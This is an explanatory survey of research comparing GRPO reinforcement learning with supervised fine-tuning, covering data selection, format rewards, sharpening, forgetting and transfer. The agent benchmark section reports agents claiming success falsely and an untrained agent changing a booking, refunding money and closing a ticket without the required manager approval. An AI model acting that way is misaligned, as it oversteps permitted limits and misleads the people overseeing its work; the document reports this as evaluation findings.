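When all the answers in a group get the same reward, they contribute no gradient, so in practice GRPO trains on prompts that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If most of its benefit comes from this selection rather than from how it updates the model, a trainer should be able to get much the same result with less compute by picking such prompts in advance and doing SFT on correct answers to them. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested this by giving GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning the same prompts and the same program to check the answers.

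### The counting experiment

Each problem in the experiment describes a short procedure on a range of whole numbers. In one problem, the model must take the numbers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 8, square each, reverse the digits of each square and find the median, using the lower of the two middle values. Six numbers remain after the filters, their reversed squares are 46, 652, 675, 4201, 61 and 4032, and the answer is 652. Each step is easy, but one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. A program can check the answer exactly.

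Chaudhry used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B-Base. To grade the difficulty of each prompt, Chaudhry sampled eight answers from the model before fine-tuning. A prompt was easy if at least six answers were right and hard if at most one was. The three training sets were 100 easy prompts, 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" set of the 73 mixed prompts with at least one right and one wrong answer.

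Chaudhry drew 192 answers per prompt from the base model for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and ran GRPO for 300 steps, each with eight prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. On a set of 100 prompts, each method therefore sampled 19,200 answers. The tuning favored rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because Chaudhry used 27 trial runs to find good settings for it but used a single recipe from earlier work for GRPO. Chaudhry trained every combination with three random seeds, and committed to the main hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before the first run. A difference counted only if it exceeded twice the spread between seeds and was in the same direction on a separate set of longer problems.

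The table shows accuracy on 300 test problems when the model always picks its most likely next token. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

GRPO's lead over rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the curated prompts is almost four times the threshold Chaudhry had set. GRPO had more rollouts there, since rejection sampling drew only 14,016 (192 answers to each of 73 prompts). But GRPO's lead was nearly as large on the other two sets, where both methods had the same number of rollouts. Chaudhry added those two comparisons after seeing the test results. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning hardly improved the model by this measure, so GRPO's lead is about as large as its total improvement over the original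 model.

GRPO's answers were also longer, and more of them hit the limit of 4,352 tokens and counted as wrong, which worked against GRPO. Even if every cut-off GRPO answer was wrong and every cut-off answer from the other method was right, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. When Chaudhry doubled the limit for testing, the lead on the curated prompts grew to 15 points. On the set of longer problems, the limit cut off between a fifth and just over half of GRPO's answers, which is too many to draw a conclusion.

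### How much of the lead is data selection

Chaudhry had predicted that curating the prompts would give rejection-sampling fine-tuning most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, the fine-tuned model scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the full mixed set. Running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points, so it is safer to conclude that curation did not help than that it did harm.

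Curation made no measurable difference to GRPO either, and the reason is fairly clear. GRPO keeps filtering its prompts as the policy improves, whereas selecting them once relies on what the starting model could do. On the mixed prompts, between 26% and 29% of groups had equal rewards during the first 25 steps. By the final 25 steps, this share had grown to between 61% and 70%.

GRPO also learns from answers sampled from the model as it trains. To test how much this matters, Chaudhry ran three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the curated prompts, sampling answers for each new round from the previous round's model. This reached 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. Several other differences could explain the remaining 7.7 points, and the experiment does not separate them. GRPO learns from wrong answers too, compares answers within a group, and in this experiment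 refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three. It also used a higher learning rate and more rollouts.

Other researchers have found a much smaller gap. Chaudhry cites 2025 work by Xiong and colleagues, in which a method that trains only on correct answers came close to GRPO. *RL in Name Only*, which Chaudhry also cites, reports comparable results for repeated filtered SFT on both right and wrong answers. Both studies used fresh answers at every iteration, and Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry had at most 100. The results are therefore compatible. SFT seems to be a poor substitute for GRPO when the answers are sampled once from the starting model, but it may be a good one when they are constantly refreshed.

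The mix of training data probably widened the gap as well. Chaudhry kept every correct answer, and a model gives far more correct answers to easy prompts, so only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept from the mixed set were to hard prompts. GRPO, by contrast, draws eight rollouts for every prompt, whatever its difficulty. Capping the number of answers per prompt would have been simple, and Chaudhry acknowledges that it might have narrowed the gap.

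Learning from wrong answers may matter more than one would expect. Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested penalties for wrong answers and rewards for correct ones separately. Training with only penalties often matched GRPO, while training with only rewards improved the model's accuracy on a single attempt but made it less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts.

### Gains that come only from formatting

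GRPO's gain looks much bigger when models sample tokens according to their probabilities, as they do in many applications, than when they always pick the most likely token. The untrained model got 42.5% of sampled answers right, the models from one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning got 51–54%, and the GRPO models got 70–77%.

Part of this gain is unrelated to counting. Chaudhry ran GRPO twice more on the mixed prompts with rewards that ignored whether the answer was right. The reward in one run was a coin flip, and in the other it was 1 for any answer that finished within the length limit and stated an explicit final result, and 0 otherwise.

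| Reward | Accuracy with the most likely tokens (%) | Accuracy with sampled tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| Coin flip | 47.7 | 33.6 |
| Format only | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| Correct answer | 78.8 | 77.1 |

The coin flips contain no information, but GRPO still makes full-sized updates from them, and 300 steps of these updates lowered the model's accuracy by almost 20 points.

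The format reward produced about half of the gain in sampled accuracy without any information about which answers were right. The scoring program takes the number on a line marked as the answer, then tries a number in a box, and otherwise uses the last whole number in the text. The untrained model gave an explicit answer line or box in 77% of its samples. In the rest, the program scored the last whole number, whether or not the model had given it as the answer. After training on the format reward, 99% of answers had an explicit result. The reward for correct answers added another 17 points of sampled accuracy, and only this reward improved accuracy when the model always picked its most likely next token.

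On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, the format-only model scored 93.2%, compared with 88.0% for the untrained model and 92.7–93.3% for the GRPO models. Formatting could therefore account for the entire improvement there. Chaudhry ran each control with only one seed, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the differences are large.

A strict scoring program can make the problem much worse. Chaudhry's first version required an exact answer line and rejected, for example, answers in bold type. It marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong out of 49,600 from the untrained model. The model had correctly answered almost a quarter of the problems the program labelled hard, but in a format it rejected. Almost any training would appear to produce a large gain over such an artificially low baseline. With the lenient version, which Chaudhry adopted before training, the share of answers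 in which the program could find no number fell from 37.1% to 0.9%.

### More reliable, or able to solve more?

Most of GRPO's gain in the counting experiment came from hard problems. With greedy decoding, the untrained model solved 29% of them and the model trained with GRPO on mixed prompts solved 58%, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning stayed between 23% and 30%. The untrained model already solved 92% of the easy problems, which left little room for improvement.

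These hard problems were not beyond the untrained model, however. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). Training that raises the per-attempt chance from 5% to 50% increases it tenfold but adds only about 4 points to pass@64.

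Chaudhry measured pass@k on 100 of the test problems. With eight attempts, the GRPO models solved 87–93% and the untrained model 80%. With 64 attempts, the untrained model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally.

Yue and colleagues reported the best-known version of this finding in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards beat their base models when $k$ is small and lose to them when $k$ is large. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning ability comes from the base model and stays within its limits. Others call this effect sharpening, because training concentrates probability on answers the model could already produce.

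Chaudhry's results are consistent with this but are a weak test of it. A model that already solves 98% of the problems has almost no room to show a new ability. With 64 attempts at a whole-number answer, a model can also get some problems right by luck, and even the model trained on coin flips reached 91%.

Sharpening would also explain why GRPO sometimes fails on hard problems. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, by Yadav, Yadav and Goyal, applied GRPO with LoRA to models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on two mathematics datasets. Accuracy levelled off as the problems got harder, and training on only the easier problems worked as well as training on all of them. A small model may never produce a correct answer to the hardest problems, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce. Chaudhry's "hard" problems, which the model solved at most once in eight attempts, were much easier than problems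 a model never solves.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range. They trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at intermediate points of pretraining, either directly or after SFT. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@32, as sharpening predicts. When applied directly, it consistently raised pass@32 as well, starting after only about 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Whether reinforcement learning narrows or widens what a model can do may therefore depend on the training that came before it. SFT may already have concentrated the model's probability on a few kinds of answer, though these results alone do not establish the cause.

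### An agent with a database check as its reward

Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a more realistic case. It tests agents, which are language models that act through software tools, on tasks such as changing a booking for a simulated customer. A program then checks the database, because agents often report success when they have done the wrong thing or nothing. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) describes a benchmark of 507 such tasks from retail, hospitality, insurance and office support. Even Claude Opus 5, which succeeded on 66.5% of attempts, succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 47.5% of tasks.

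Microsoft then used the database check as a reward and trained the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B for 50 steps of GRPO. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), an account from the Korean PyTorch community, gives the results on the benchmark:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once in 20 | 453 | 446 |

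The number of tasks that the agent passed every time nearly tripled, though its average success rate rose by only 9 percentage points. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, it has only a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, but at 99% that chance is 82%. The last few points of reliability matter a great deal in customer service.

In one task described in *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. The untrained model changed the room anyway, refunded money and closed the ticket in 15 of 20 attempts. The trained model left the booking and its payments alone in all 20.

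The benchmark is also a better test of sharpening than the counting problems, because the untrained agent failed 54 tasks on every attempt, which left room for new abilities to appear. After training, the number of tasks it solved at least once fell by seven. A change that small could be chance, but it gives no sign that the agent could solve a wider range of tasks. Neither run was long, however, and 50 steps for the agent or 300 for the counting model provide little evidence of what thousands of steps on varied problems would do.

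Microsoft chose 187 training tasks on which the untrained agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, the same principle as Chaudhry's curated set. Comparing the agent before and after training cannot show how much of the gain rejection-sampling fine-tuning would have achieved on those tasks, which Microsoft has not published. PyTorchKR also points out that Microsoft describes the benchmark inconsistently. Microsoft's post describes it as coming from outside the training distribution, while the notes accompanying the code describe new tasks from the same kinds of workflow and explicitly do not claim that they are outside the distribution.

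### SFT on answers from outside the model

In the counting experiment, both methods learned from the model's own answers. SFT often uses answers written by people or by a stronger model, which can contain knowledge that the model being trained lacks. This difference is the main limit on how far the results generalize to SFT, but the experiment also used only one artificial task and one small model.

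Sarı's *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs Reinforcement Learning*, published on the website of the analyst firm AIMultiple, reports the opposite ranking. The task was to make credit decisions that depended on an override for VIP customers, which no prompt mentioned. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 34% before training, 43% after GRPO and 88% after SFT. The figures deserve caution given the source and the single test, but SFT's advantage is plausible. An SFT example for a VIP customer contains the decision that the rule requires, whereas a model trained with GRPO has to find that decision by trial and error and gets only a score for it.

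The theory supports the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning often beats direct training on the same preference data, even though a model cannot create new information by sampling from itself and passing human preferences through a reward model can only lose information. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) find that the best-supported explanation is that, for many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn the simple check from fairly little data, and reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that do well on it. For counting problems and database tasks, checking is far simpler than doing the work. The difference is presumably much smaller for a secret rule about VIP customers, since without knowing the rule one can neither make the decision nor check it.

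Many trainers do SFT on good examples before applying GRPO. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026), which trained English and Hindi models to answer with citations, GRPO added very little after SFT. SFT on reference answers had already brought the scores for citations and invented facts close to their best possible values, which left little room for GRPO to improve them. The KL penalty, with a weight of 0.04, may also have kept the models too close to the SFT versions.

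Room for improvement does not guarantee a gain either. That is the conclusion of Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* (2026), a comparison on structured outputs from a public dataset, with the difficulty of the task controlled. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) illustrates the point. In that work a model generated code skeletons, and the score was the number of edits needed to reach the correct structure, so lower was better. Training started GRPO from models that had been through the SFT examples different numbers of times:

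- After 4 passes, 2,000 steps of GRPO improved the score only from 31.7 to 30.5, even though this model had plenty of room to improve.
- After 6 passes, the score improved from 33.0 to 28.1.
- After 12 passes, the model began at 24.4, the best score SFT achieved, and GRPO barely changed it.

The best final results came from models with 8 to 10 passes. These models had learned the task well enough to produce some good answers, and their answers still varied enough for GRPO to reinforce the better ones.

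However, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found no significant correlation between a model's accuracy after SFT and its accuracy after GRPO. Still, GRPO led to higher accuracy after every kind of SFT than it did alone. Even SFT on eight corrupted examples, which taught only the form of an answer, led to a final accuracy of 69.3%. A few examples of the right form may be enough when the model can already do the reasoning, whereas the code skeletons were probably unfamiliar enough to need many more.

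## What the model forgets and how far its new skill transfers

When a shop trains a model to answer customers whose parcels are late, the model may also get better at answering complaints about broken goods, which researchers call transfer. It may get worse at translating product descriptions, which they call forgetting. Poor transfer and forgetting are easy to confuse because both show up as a low score on a task outside the training data.

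### Two games with changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested transfer by changing the rules of two tasks after training. In the card game, the model has to write an equation that equals 24, using each of four playing cards once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows written walking directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions ("northeast") and was tested with relative ones ("slightly left"). The prompt stated the rule each time. Both tasks had a text version and an image version.

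Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT, because without it the model gave rambling answers and reinforcement learning failed. Starting from a saved copy of the resulting model, they continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal computation. For tests under the changed rules, the table shows the percentage of card problems solved and the percentage of correct navigation steps.

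| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The losses from SFT are mostly much larger than the gains from reinforcement learning, so this famous result about transfer largely reflects forgetting. The starting model already got 80.8% of the text navigation steps right under the unfamiliar rule, and further SFT destroyed that ability. Presumably the model kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for.

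The gains on the card game also depended on retries, in which a program told the model what was wrong with its answer and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning added 6 points under the changed rule with ten rounds of checking, but only 0.5 with one round. Transfer to new images was stronger. After training on routes in New York, the model's score on routes in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

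In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data), Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated both tasks and tested many more checkpoints. At the end of training they got the same ranking as Chu and colleagues. But the score under the changed rule had peaked early in SFT, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama on the card game. Reinforcement learning recovered only part of what later SFT had lost, so its final model still scored below that early SFT checkpoint. It helped only when it started from SFT checkpoints that already solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the training rule.

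Loss and accuracy on the training rule kept improving long after the peak, so a trainer who watched only those curves would have missed it. With reinforcement learning, the trainer doesn't have to find the right stopping point. That is useful, but it is a smaller advantage than Chu and colleagues' title, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", claims.

### When SFT transfers

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that many failures of SFT come from stopping too early, from poor examples or from a weak model. They had Qwen3-32B write long solutions, including false starts and checks, to 20,480 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on only the correct ones. After one pass through the examples, the model's mathematics scores had improved a lot, but some other scores had barely changed and others had fallen, as earlier researchers had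 reported. After eight passes, most of those other scores were above the original model's. The model wrote very long, wandering answers while these scores were low, and its answers became shorter as the scores recovered.

Repetition mattered more than variety. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, eight passes over 2,500 examples led to 59.9% on graduate-level science questions, while one pass over 20,000 examples led to 46.8%. The kind of example mattered too:

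| Training data for the 14B model | Science questions (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| The same, final solutions only | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| Same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 38.4 | 20.4 |
| A number game with long reasoning | 53.0 | 43.8 |

In the number game, Countdown, the model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target number. The game involves almost no knowledge of science or programming, so the model probably transferred a habit of trying something, checking it and going back. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test after training on the same mathematics examples. Its answers stayed long, and it seems to have learned to imitate careful reasoning without actually reasoning carefully.

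Ren and colleagues also trained the same 14B model with GRPO, using the same problems and number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because they did not match total computation and GRPO's results depend heavily on its setup. SFT also had help that GRPO did not, because its examples came from a larger model.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether SFT transfers less well than GRPO simply because it trains on less data. Their GRPO setup samples eight answers per prompt, whereas SFT usually gets one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve reasoning tasks outside mathematics. GRPO raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did about as well as GRPO on mathematics but worse on the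 other tasks. Increasing the SFT data to 39,000 correct answers, as many as GRPO had seen, nearly closed the gap.

Adding 98,000 wrong answers, to match GRPO's total, closed the gap completely. This is surprising because SFT makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it trains on. Hou and colleagues suggest that a solution with a wrong result still contains many correct steps. They also used a language model to label the methods used in the solutions and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and the trained models used those methods to solve more of the questions outside mathematics.

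SFT on the best mixture transferred better than GRPO. This is good evidence that nothing in the SFT loss prevents transfer. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can be skipped, because 90% of the mixture came from a model already trained with GRPO.

The averages may also reflect both reasoning and answer formatting. In the experiments with one answer per problem, several SFT models scored about 1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2% and the GRPO model 45.7%. Scores far below chance suggest that the scoring program often could not find an answer, so part of GRPO's apparent transfer here may come from stating answers clearly.

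### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee transfer either. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train agents in one of five environments, including a web shop, a search engine and a simulated household, and tested them in the other four. With Qwen2.5-7B, training raised the score in the training environment by 15 to 65 points, but the average change in the other environments was between −3 and +7 points.

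Within one environment, the skill transferred well. An agent trained only on easy shopping tasks improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones. Transfer between environments depended on how similar their required knowledge, observations and permitted actions were. An agent trained to move around a grid world fell from 28.6 to 10.3 in the web shop, so on-policy training can damage an existing skill. Training in several environments one after another caused little forgetting, and training on a mixture gave the best overall balance. These comparisons are with the untrained model, so they do not show whether SFT would have transferred better or worse. Someone building an agent should probably train it in every environment where it will have to work.

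### How much each method forgets

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting by training four Llama and Qwen chat models on one task at a time and averaging the change in score on tasks they weren't trained on. The SFT examples were correct answers from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

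| Training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Knowledge questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with smaller losses from SFT. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but SFT then did not reach the same score on the new task, even with more training passes. SFT also harmed ordinary conversation. Judges preferred the original Llama's replies to GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons. This rate was 42.0% after GRPO but fell to 0% after SFT on Countdown, which suggests that the SFT model had stopped writing normal replies.

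Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's safety training. Ren and colleagues observed this after SFT, while Chen and colleagues' average scores, which include two safety tests, hardly changed after GRPO. The evidence is too limited to assume that either method preserves safety training, so developers should repeat their safety tests after any fine-tuning.

### Forward and reverse KL

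Chen and colleagues explain the difference in forgetting through the KL divergence, whose value depends on the order of the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[\log P(y) - \log Q(y)\big]$$

Let $P$ be a target distribution and $Q$ the policy. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, averages over answers drawn from the target. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, averages over answers drawn from the policy, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Suppose the target gives 49.5% to each of two good replies and 1% to a bad one. Here are the divergences for two possible policies:

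| Probabilities of good reply A, good reply B and the bad reply | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL strongly penalizes the policy that rarely writes reply B. Reverse KL penalizes that policy less, but does penalize the one that often writes the bad reply. A peak in a distribution is called a mode, so researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

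SFT minimises the forward KL from the distribution that produced the examples, because its loss equals that divergence plus a constant. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ minimises a reverse KL:

$$J(\theta) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \text{constant}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The target $\pi^*$ is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted in favor of high-reward answers.

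This suggests that reinforcement learning should forget more, because reverse KL lets a policy abandon a mode. Chen and colleagues simulated a target with 75% of its probability in an old mode and 25% in a new one. A policy limited to one mode had to leave the old mode to reach the new one, and it forgot slightly more with reverse KL. Its overlap with the old mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.70 with reverse KL and 0.64 with forward KL.

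The result changed when the policy started with two modes, one roughly on the old target and one some distance from the new target. Reverse KL moved the second mode onto the new target and left the first almost unchanged. Forward KL stretched the second mode towards the new target and took probability from the first, which reduced the overlap by 0.12. A language model has many modes, so the two-mode policy is the better analogy.

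The simulation illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it. Forward KL needed a learning rate fifteen times as high to learn the new mode at all, and the higher rate may have caused some of its forgetting. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new mode was further away.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a simpler rule, that a model forgets more when training moves it further from its starting distribution. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.6. Removing the wrong answer and keeping the proportions of the others raises A to 0.75 and B to 0.25. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is $-\log 0.4$, or 0.92. SFT on answers from a teacher who always writes B would instead raise B to 1, at a divergence of $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30. Both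 policies are always right, but the SFT policy is much further from the original model.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct policy nearest to the starting one. To test whether this distance matters for forgetting, they trained a small network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, accepting any even digit as the label for an image of an even digit. They then measured how much the network had forgotten about classifying pictures of clothing, which it had learned earlier. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%. In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%. This divergence compares the model before and after training,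 whereas the forward and reverse KL in the training objectives compare the policy with a target.

Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels for the digits were closest to the original network's outputs. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. When they instead used SFT to train a network on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, the two networks matched. How much a model forgets therefore depends on which correct answers it learns, and reinforcement learning is one way of choosing them.

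Chen and colleagues found a looser connection. Across their two smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which accounts for only about 27% of the variation. When a small Qwen model was trained with SFT on its own answers to knowledge questions, the divergence was just 3.0, but its performance on other tasks fell by 14 points. GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 34.9 in the same model, with a drop of less than 1 point. Divergences on different tasks may not be comparable, since they can add up over long answers. Within each task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. KL divergence therefore looks useful for comparing GRPO with SFT on the same task, but a trainer can't use it to determine how much a model has forgotten.

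### Correct answers in another style

A teacher may always answer 2 + 2 with "4", although "four" and "The answer is 4" are equally correct. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether copying such a preference can by itself make a model forget. They studied a simple classifier with two possible meanings, several interchangeable tokens for each meaning, and a teacher who was always correct.

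For the same prompt and the same model, SFT and reinforcement learning change the meaning part of the classifier in the same direction, but they affect the style part differently. The reward is the same for every correct token, so reinforcement learning doesn't give style preferences to a model that has none. SFT raises the scores of the teacher's favorite tokens, especially for prompts like those in the new task. If the teacher has a strong favorite for "yes" but spreads its choices evenly over the words for "no", the favorite "yes" token can end up with the highest score on prompts where the answer is "no". Liang and colleagues prove that in this case a model trained with SFT makes errors on a task it had already mastered, while one trained with reinforcement learning makes none.

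This fits the digits experiment, where the choice among correct labels determined how much the model forgot, and it adds a mechanism for the forgetting. The proof requires that the model start with no style preference and that training follow the exact average gradient. Real models start with strong preferences and learn from a limited number of sampled answers, so reinforcement learning will not preserve old skills perfectly. If the teacher has no style preference either, the harmful drift disappears from SFT too.

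### Bringing SFT closer to the model

If the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm, better data should reduce forgetting in SFT. Chen and colleagues tested this with three sources. SFT on correct answers written by the starting model caused a lot of forgetting. SFT on new answers, sampled from the current model at the start of each pass, matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Sampling once per pass is a practical compromise because it takes much less compute than sampling at every update.

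Sampling new solutions from the model doesn't help when it can't solve the problem. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) instead starts from an expert's solution and rewrites it gradually. At each step, the model generates a new version of part of the solution that keeps the expert's information. The algorithm is more likely to accept the new version if it is more probable under the starting model. Ordinary SFT on the rewritten solutions did better on chemistry than both SFT on the originals and an on-policy form of distillation, and it preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The rewriting aims at the same distribution as in the example with answers A and B, which is the starting model's probabilities restricted to correct answers.

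Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, avoid much of the forgetting without on-policy data. They first train an ordinary SFT model. They then move a second copy of the original model towards it in small steps, each aimed at a mixture of the copy's current predictions and the SFT model's. On two tasks, ordinary SFT degraded earlier abilities by over 53%, and this method cut the loss to under 5% with nearly the same gain. Why it works is less clear, because in their idealised analysis the steps eventually reach the ordinary SFT model's predictions. The benefit must therefore come from stopping before that point, from imperfect steps or from behavior on prompts outside the training data.

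### What belongs to reinforcement learning itself

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on answers freshly sampled from the model, weights them by their advantages and often adds a KL penalty. Removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, except when they trained the Llama models to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group as GRPO does. With a reward of 1 or 0, it amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning on fresh answers. REINFORCE caused little forgetting in most cases, but it improved Llama-3.1-8B by only 7.5 points on Countdown, compared with 60.4 for GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues, using chemistry questions, also found little forgetting when they trained only on fresh correct answers. Offline training still caused about as much forgetting as SFT when they added wrong answers to it.

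The protection against forgetting therefore seems to come mainly from on-policy data, and SFT can get most of it by training on such data. GRPO still often produces larger gains on the new task because it compares right and wrong answers. Chaudhry's counting experiment is consistent with this, since refreshing the SFT data closed only part of the accuracy gap. Better transfer is the advantage least clearly due to reinforcement learning, because it shrank or disappeared when SFT had enough varied examples or stopped at the right time.

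The rewards in these forgetting experiments came from programs that checked correctness. An LLM judge may also reward a particular tone or layout, which would again push the model toward a style, as Liang and colleagues' reward does not. Training with a judge may therefore cause more forgetting than GRPO did in these experiments, even though every answer is on-policy.

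## Choosing a method and preparing the model and prompts

Before training, a trainer should measure how well the model does the task with a good prompt, because it may not need training. If it does need training, the choice of method depends mostly on whether good example answers exist, whether answers are easier to score than to write, and whether the model already succeeds some of the time.

### Measuring the prompted model

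Suppose the shop's model writes a good reply to 40% of customers with late parcels. Someone who reads fifty of the bad replies may find that the order-lookup tool returned no delivery date, or that the instructions left out when staff may offer a refund. Fixing either might take an afternoon. Training the model without fixing the tool could teach it to invent delivery dates. The scoring needs checking too, since Chaudhry's first scoring program rejected thousands of correct answers because of their format.

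It is best to sample several answers to each prompt, because an average success rate doesn't show how success varies between prompts. With an average of 50%, the model might get every prompt right half the time, which suits GRPO very well. It might also solve half of the prompts every time and never solve the others, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from.

A stronger model with a good prompt is also worth measuring, because it may make fine-tuning unnecessary. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* compared a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which received one or two similar solved examples with each building regulation. The fine-tuned model produced more accurate code skeletons. The skeletons had to match one project's names and structure, which a general model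 is unlikely to guess.

### Prompt optimisation

Software can also improve the prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple prompt and runs the model on a few tasks. A language model then reads the full record of those runs, including the reasoning, error messages and scores. It works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one task, so it can still build on a useful idea from a prompt that is mediocre overall.

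One of the prompts, for the second step of a two-step search, began as a one-line request for a query. The optimised version instructed the model to look for what the first search had missed and to avoid paraphrasing the question. For example, if the first search had found the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

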